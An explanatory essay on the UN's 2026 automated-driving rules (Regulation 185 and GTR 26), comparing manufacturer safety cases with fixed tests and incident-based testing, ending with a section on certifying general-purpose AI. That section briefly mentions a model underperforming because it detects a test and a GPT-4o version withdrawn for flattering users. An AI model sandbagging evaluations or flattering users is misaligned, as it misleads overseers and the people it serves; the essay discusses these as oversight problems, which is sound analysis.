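An authority can hide and vary its tests only if it can describe the conditions they should cover. Those conditions are very hard to describe for a car that drives itself through a city. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for rules that put less weight on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's own evidence of safety.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

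The rules cover automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries in the 1958 Agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 has largely the same technical content and is for members of the 1998 Agreement. Those members decide separately what to put into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve members, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for the global regulation on 24 June and three abstained.

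Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can grant an approval under it. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object within six months. It would then take effect on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027, except for parties that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect roughly one month after the vote, which does not match the notification.

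Under the draft global regulation on automated driving systems (ADS), the maker has to show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical limits on driving performance, whereas Regulation 157 has a formula for when a lane-keeping car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in.

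In place of such limits, the maker needs a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car is out of use. It must also write a safety case, test the system in simulation, on a track and in traffic, and report on its performance after release. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

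Fixed tests, such as brake tests, still apply to much of the vehicle. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to make clear that they cover self-driving vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

### What the authority checks

The authority's work has four parts:

1. It audits the safety management system, much as authorities already audit software update procedures under Regulation 156.
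2. It assesses the maker's test environments, especially whether the simulator's results match reality.
3. It assesses the safety case.
4. It can run confirmatory tests of its own, in simulation, on a track or on the road. Under the global regulation, each country decides whether to do this.

In a self-parking car's safety case, one claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians on every level of the car parks it may use. The maker argues that the darkest level has 20 lux, that the car's detector works down to 10 lux, and that the simulations cover every combination of slope, light and body size. The evidence is 50,000 simulated drives and 320 real ones. An assessor can find a gap in this argument without a test drive, by asking whether anyone measured the light when a lamp had failed.

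The confirmatory tests are likely to be few, so they can disprove a maker's claim more easily than they can confirm it. Suppose the maker claims a failure rate of 0.1% and the assessor drives ten cases drawn at random from the same conditions. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing any failure is only 1%, so a single failure is a good reason to doubt it. Ten drives without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%.

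Much therefore depends on which cases the assessor picks. Draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), bases the choice on the system's features, its operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the maker's claims and test at or beyond the limits of the operating conditions. A proposal from SAE International, an engineering standards body, would let the assessor identify scenarios missing from the maker's evidence and ask for more tests. Without this power, an assessor who worked from the maker's list would miss the same scenarios the maker did.

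The guidance proposals are less definite about how much testing is enough. The assessor can judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, though according to a footnote none of these is enough alone. One proposal from the European Commission explains what "sufficient" testing means for the fallback response, which brings the car to a safe state when the system cannot continue. The revised text drops its references to statistical sample sizes and instead encourages the maker to justify the number of scenarios. An authority that wants a stated failure rate at a stated confidence level will have to ask for it.

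Collisions during testing would not automatically prevent approval. SAE proposed that the maker should find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show how the final version addresses it. This is sensible for faults that engineers can isolate, but for a retrained network the authority should also ask for new test runs.

### Why fixed tests are hard to replace

In a fixed test, a car either stops before the dummy or hits it. An authority with a track and a dummy can check this in a day, a second laboratory can repeat the test, and a maker that fails knows what to fix. Buyers and regulators can also compare results when two makers take the same test. Two safety cases may use different arguments and evidence, so an assessor who accepts both still cannot say which car is safer.

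Carmakers have argued for measurable requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, objects that the draft global regulation does not define a competent and careful driver or explain how to measure whether a system is equivalent to one. The draft also does not specify how many scenarios are sufficient, which the Alliance says leaves makers with an infinite range of situations to test. NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards of this kind did not yet exist.

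The Alliance doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft calls for. It points out that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no appeals procedure. These are serious problems for a maker with a product ready to sell. But the Alliance's members would also bear the cost of a review, and it wants the United States to keep self-certification, with document checks and enforcement instead of approval before sale. It still supported the June vote.

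Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants independent assessment of safety claims. It warns that a safety case could otherwise become a "documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It also asks for objective criteria for comparing the system with a human driver. Since the two organisations disagree about who should review the evidence, their agreement on the need for such criteria is hard to attribute to self-interest. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 is an example of a measurable definition for one situation.

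### Why safety cases are attractive anyway

A fixed test covers only the problems its writers thought of. The original version of Regulation 157 had no false-alarm test, so an authority could approve a lane-keeping car that braked hard for manhole lids. Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer has to identify hazards itself, and needless braking in fast traffic is an obvious one, whether or not it is listed in the regulation.

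Safety cases also adapt more easily to new designs and rules. A test of how quickly a driver takes back the steering wheel is useless for a car without one, but its maker can still argue that the car reaches a safe stop by itself. If a country changes its traffic law, the duty to obey traffic rules applies to the new law at once, without a vote in Geneva on a supplement. Carmakers' associations praised this flexibility when the forum adopted the rules. Consumer Reports sees a similar benefit for software updates, since the maker has to keep its safety claims valid as the system changes.

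Keeping tests unpublished stops a maker from memorising the answers, but the maker can do something similar in a safety case by choosing claims that its evidence happens to support. The maker knows far more about the product than the assessor does. A long, well-written argument can hide a weak step, and people who already believe a product is safe are unlikely to look for one.

This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A 2009 official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, and having people who know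 the aircraft write them.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Alliance notes that the draft global regulation does not specify whether reviewers must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. An internal reviewer may understand the system better but be less willing to delay its launch. An authority can partly compensate by choosing its confirmatory tests before it reads the maker's conclusions.

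Some regulators already combine the two approaches. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles supplements performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's documentation because, according to EUR-Lex, the systems are so complex. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation. The standards will apply to Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not.

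This combination makes sense for other regulators too. Where an authority can write a clear pass criterion, as for stopping before a pedestrian, it can make the test compulsory and require the result in the safety case. The safety case's argument then has to cover only what the tests leave out. The drawback is that requirements become somewhat less uniform across countries, so a maker that satisfies Regulation 185 may still need extra tests for China.

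### The next round of changes

The UN's experts have started revising the rules before the first approval. GlobalAutoRegs describes a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments, with interim drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The group's first official meeting is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. Its topics include system updates, the safety case and incident reporting.

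The guidance document explains the rules without adding duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the vehicle forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect. The first assessors may therefore have to work from a draft.

In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. A traceability table reveals such gaps. They matter even when there are few fixed tests, because an authority that uses the assessment chapter as its checklist could overlook a requirement.

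Japan has raised the harder problem of end-to-end systems, used in some newer cars, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. In a conventional design, the maker can argue that the detector finds pedestrians and that a separate program brakes for whatever the detector finds. An end-to-end system does not have these separate parts, so the safety case has to rely much more on observed behaviour. Japan also says it is difficult to reproduce such a system's behaviour and to find the cause of an accident.

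The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, an audited set of company procedures for data, training, testing and changes. Its intended benefits include avoiding the need for special test procedures for each AI product and for new approvals when models are updated (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This would save a lot of work, but good procedures do not guarantee that a particular update is harmless, so authorities would still need to spot-check updates.

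The United States is working on voluntary guidance instead of binding rules. NHTSA plans to release it chapter by chapter and is taking comments until July 2027. Possible topics include safety cases and safety management systems.

### How incidents can become tests

Cars in use make many trips and encounter situations that no test writer imagined. Suppose a parking car fails once in a million trips. The authority would need about three million test runs without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 10,000 cars making two trips a day completes 7.3 million trips a year and would have about seven such failures on average, but people may get hurt in them.

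Under the new rules, makers must notify the authority promptly of critical incidents, send follow-up reports on critical and significant ones, and periodically report wider trends. The cars must also record data that helps investigators reconstruct what happened.

An authority could turn an incident into a test in five steps. In this invented example, a parking car hits a pushchair at the bottom of a wet ramp:

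1. Investigators use the car's records to establish its speed, the light and what the system detected. They find that reflections from the wet floor hid the pushchair from the camera.
2. Testers recreate the scene and run the software version that failed. If that version stops every time, they have not captured the cause and need to look again.
3. They widen the test to other ramps, angles of light and small objects, so that the maker cannot pass by correcting one scene.
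4. They write the pass criterion, enter the test in the traceability table beside the duty to avoid collisions, and add it to the pool.
5. They run it on the corrected version and on other makers' cars, which may have the same weakness.

The maker knows about the accident and will prepare for it, so testers should keep some of the variations hidden. They should also exclude the results from any estimate of the overall failure rate, because they chose the scene for its difficulty.

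The UN rules do not yet spell out this whole process. Guidance on developing scenarios from in-service monitoring was still being prepared in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October the European Commission proposed explicitly linking in-service findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. In-use safety assessment of automated driving "remains conceptual, not yet operational", according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

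Regulators also disagree with industry about which incidents to report. The Alliance complains that the draft's threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a minor knock to a sensor can leave a car needing a tow truck. Consumer Reports wants makers to report the distance driven as well. A list of ten crashes doesn't show whether they happened over one million miles or ten million, a tenfold difference in the crash rate.

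Near misses could provide earlier warnings. The European Commission tested two simple indicators on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832; guessing would score 0.5. The indicators are therefore useful for choosing which recordings to examine. But an authority should not treat each alarm as a failure, because crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false.

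### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A carmaker has to state its system's operating conditions, such as the types of road, speeds, weather and light. An assessor can then check whether the evidence covers rain if the car is allowed to drive in it. A general-purpose language model has no comparable limits. The same model may explain a prescription, write software and make purchases for its user, so nobody can list all the situations its safety case would have to cover.

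The vehicle approach works better for a product built on such a model, because the company can restrict what the product does. The table compares the two.

| Part of the vehicle rules | Medicines chatbot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Questions about listed medicines, in stated languages | Almost any request |
| Human comparison | A competent pharmacist | No single profession |
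| Confirmatory tests | Questions drawn from real use | Tests for named dangers, such as help with making poisons |
| In-service reports | Complaints and samples of conversations | The same for hosted models; very little for models that people download and run themselves |
| Response to a serious fault | Suspend the chatbot | Suspend a hosted model; downloaded copies stay in use |

If a medical chatbot also answers questions about home-made explosives, its safety case must cover those answers, even if its terms of use limit it to medicine. The company should therefore test the filter that refuses other subjects as thoroughly as it tests the medical answers.

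*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for the most capable general models, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. Developers would need permission before they start training any model that is planned to use more than a set amount of computation. The developer would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities will grow, and show that safety and security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments for each one. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a card stating the conditions under which the developer may release it.

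This card would serve some of the same purposes as a car's operating conditions. The process also starts early enough to address a danger that cars do not pose, that someone may steal a model or use it inside the company before any release. Training a model is so expensive that the process would cover few of them, which would let regulators examine each in depth.

The hardest part is still deciding what to put on the list. According to *Certified Safe*, the major challenges include writing specific and complete requirements and creating experiments that reliably test them. Aircraft certifiers can draw on decades of accident investigations for both, but regulators of general-purpose AI have much less to draw on. An approval process would let these regulators require tests, but they would still have to work out which tests to use.

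If an AI system has no specified operating conditions, its developer can limit the safety claim to a particular harm. The developer might claim that its model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and support this by having experts try to get such help from a version without safeguards. If even that version lacks the necessary knowledge, the many ways of wording a request matter much less. The claim holds only until there is a more capable version, and only if the model did not underperform because it detected the test. Regulators would need separate claims for other dangers, and nobody can be sure that the list of dangers is complete.

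In-service monitoring carries over more easily, at least for hosted models. After OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, it said it would add tests for flattery to its pre-release checks. Vehicle authorities need the same path from incident to test. A provider can also store far more conversations than a carmaker can store drives. But a car crash leaves damage that somebody has to explain, whereas a conversation in which a chatbot recommends the wrong dose may look ordinary, and the person who took the medicine may never report what happened. A regulator therefore needs information from hospitals and poison centres as well as the provider's logs.
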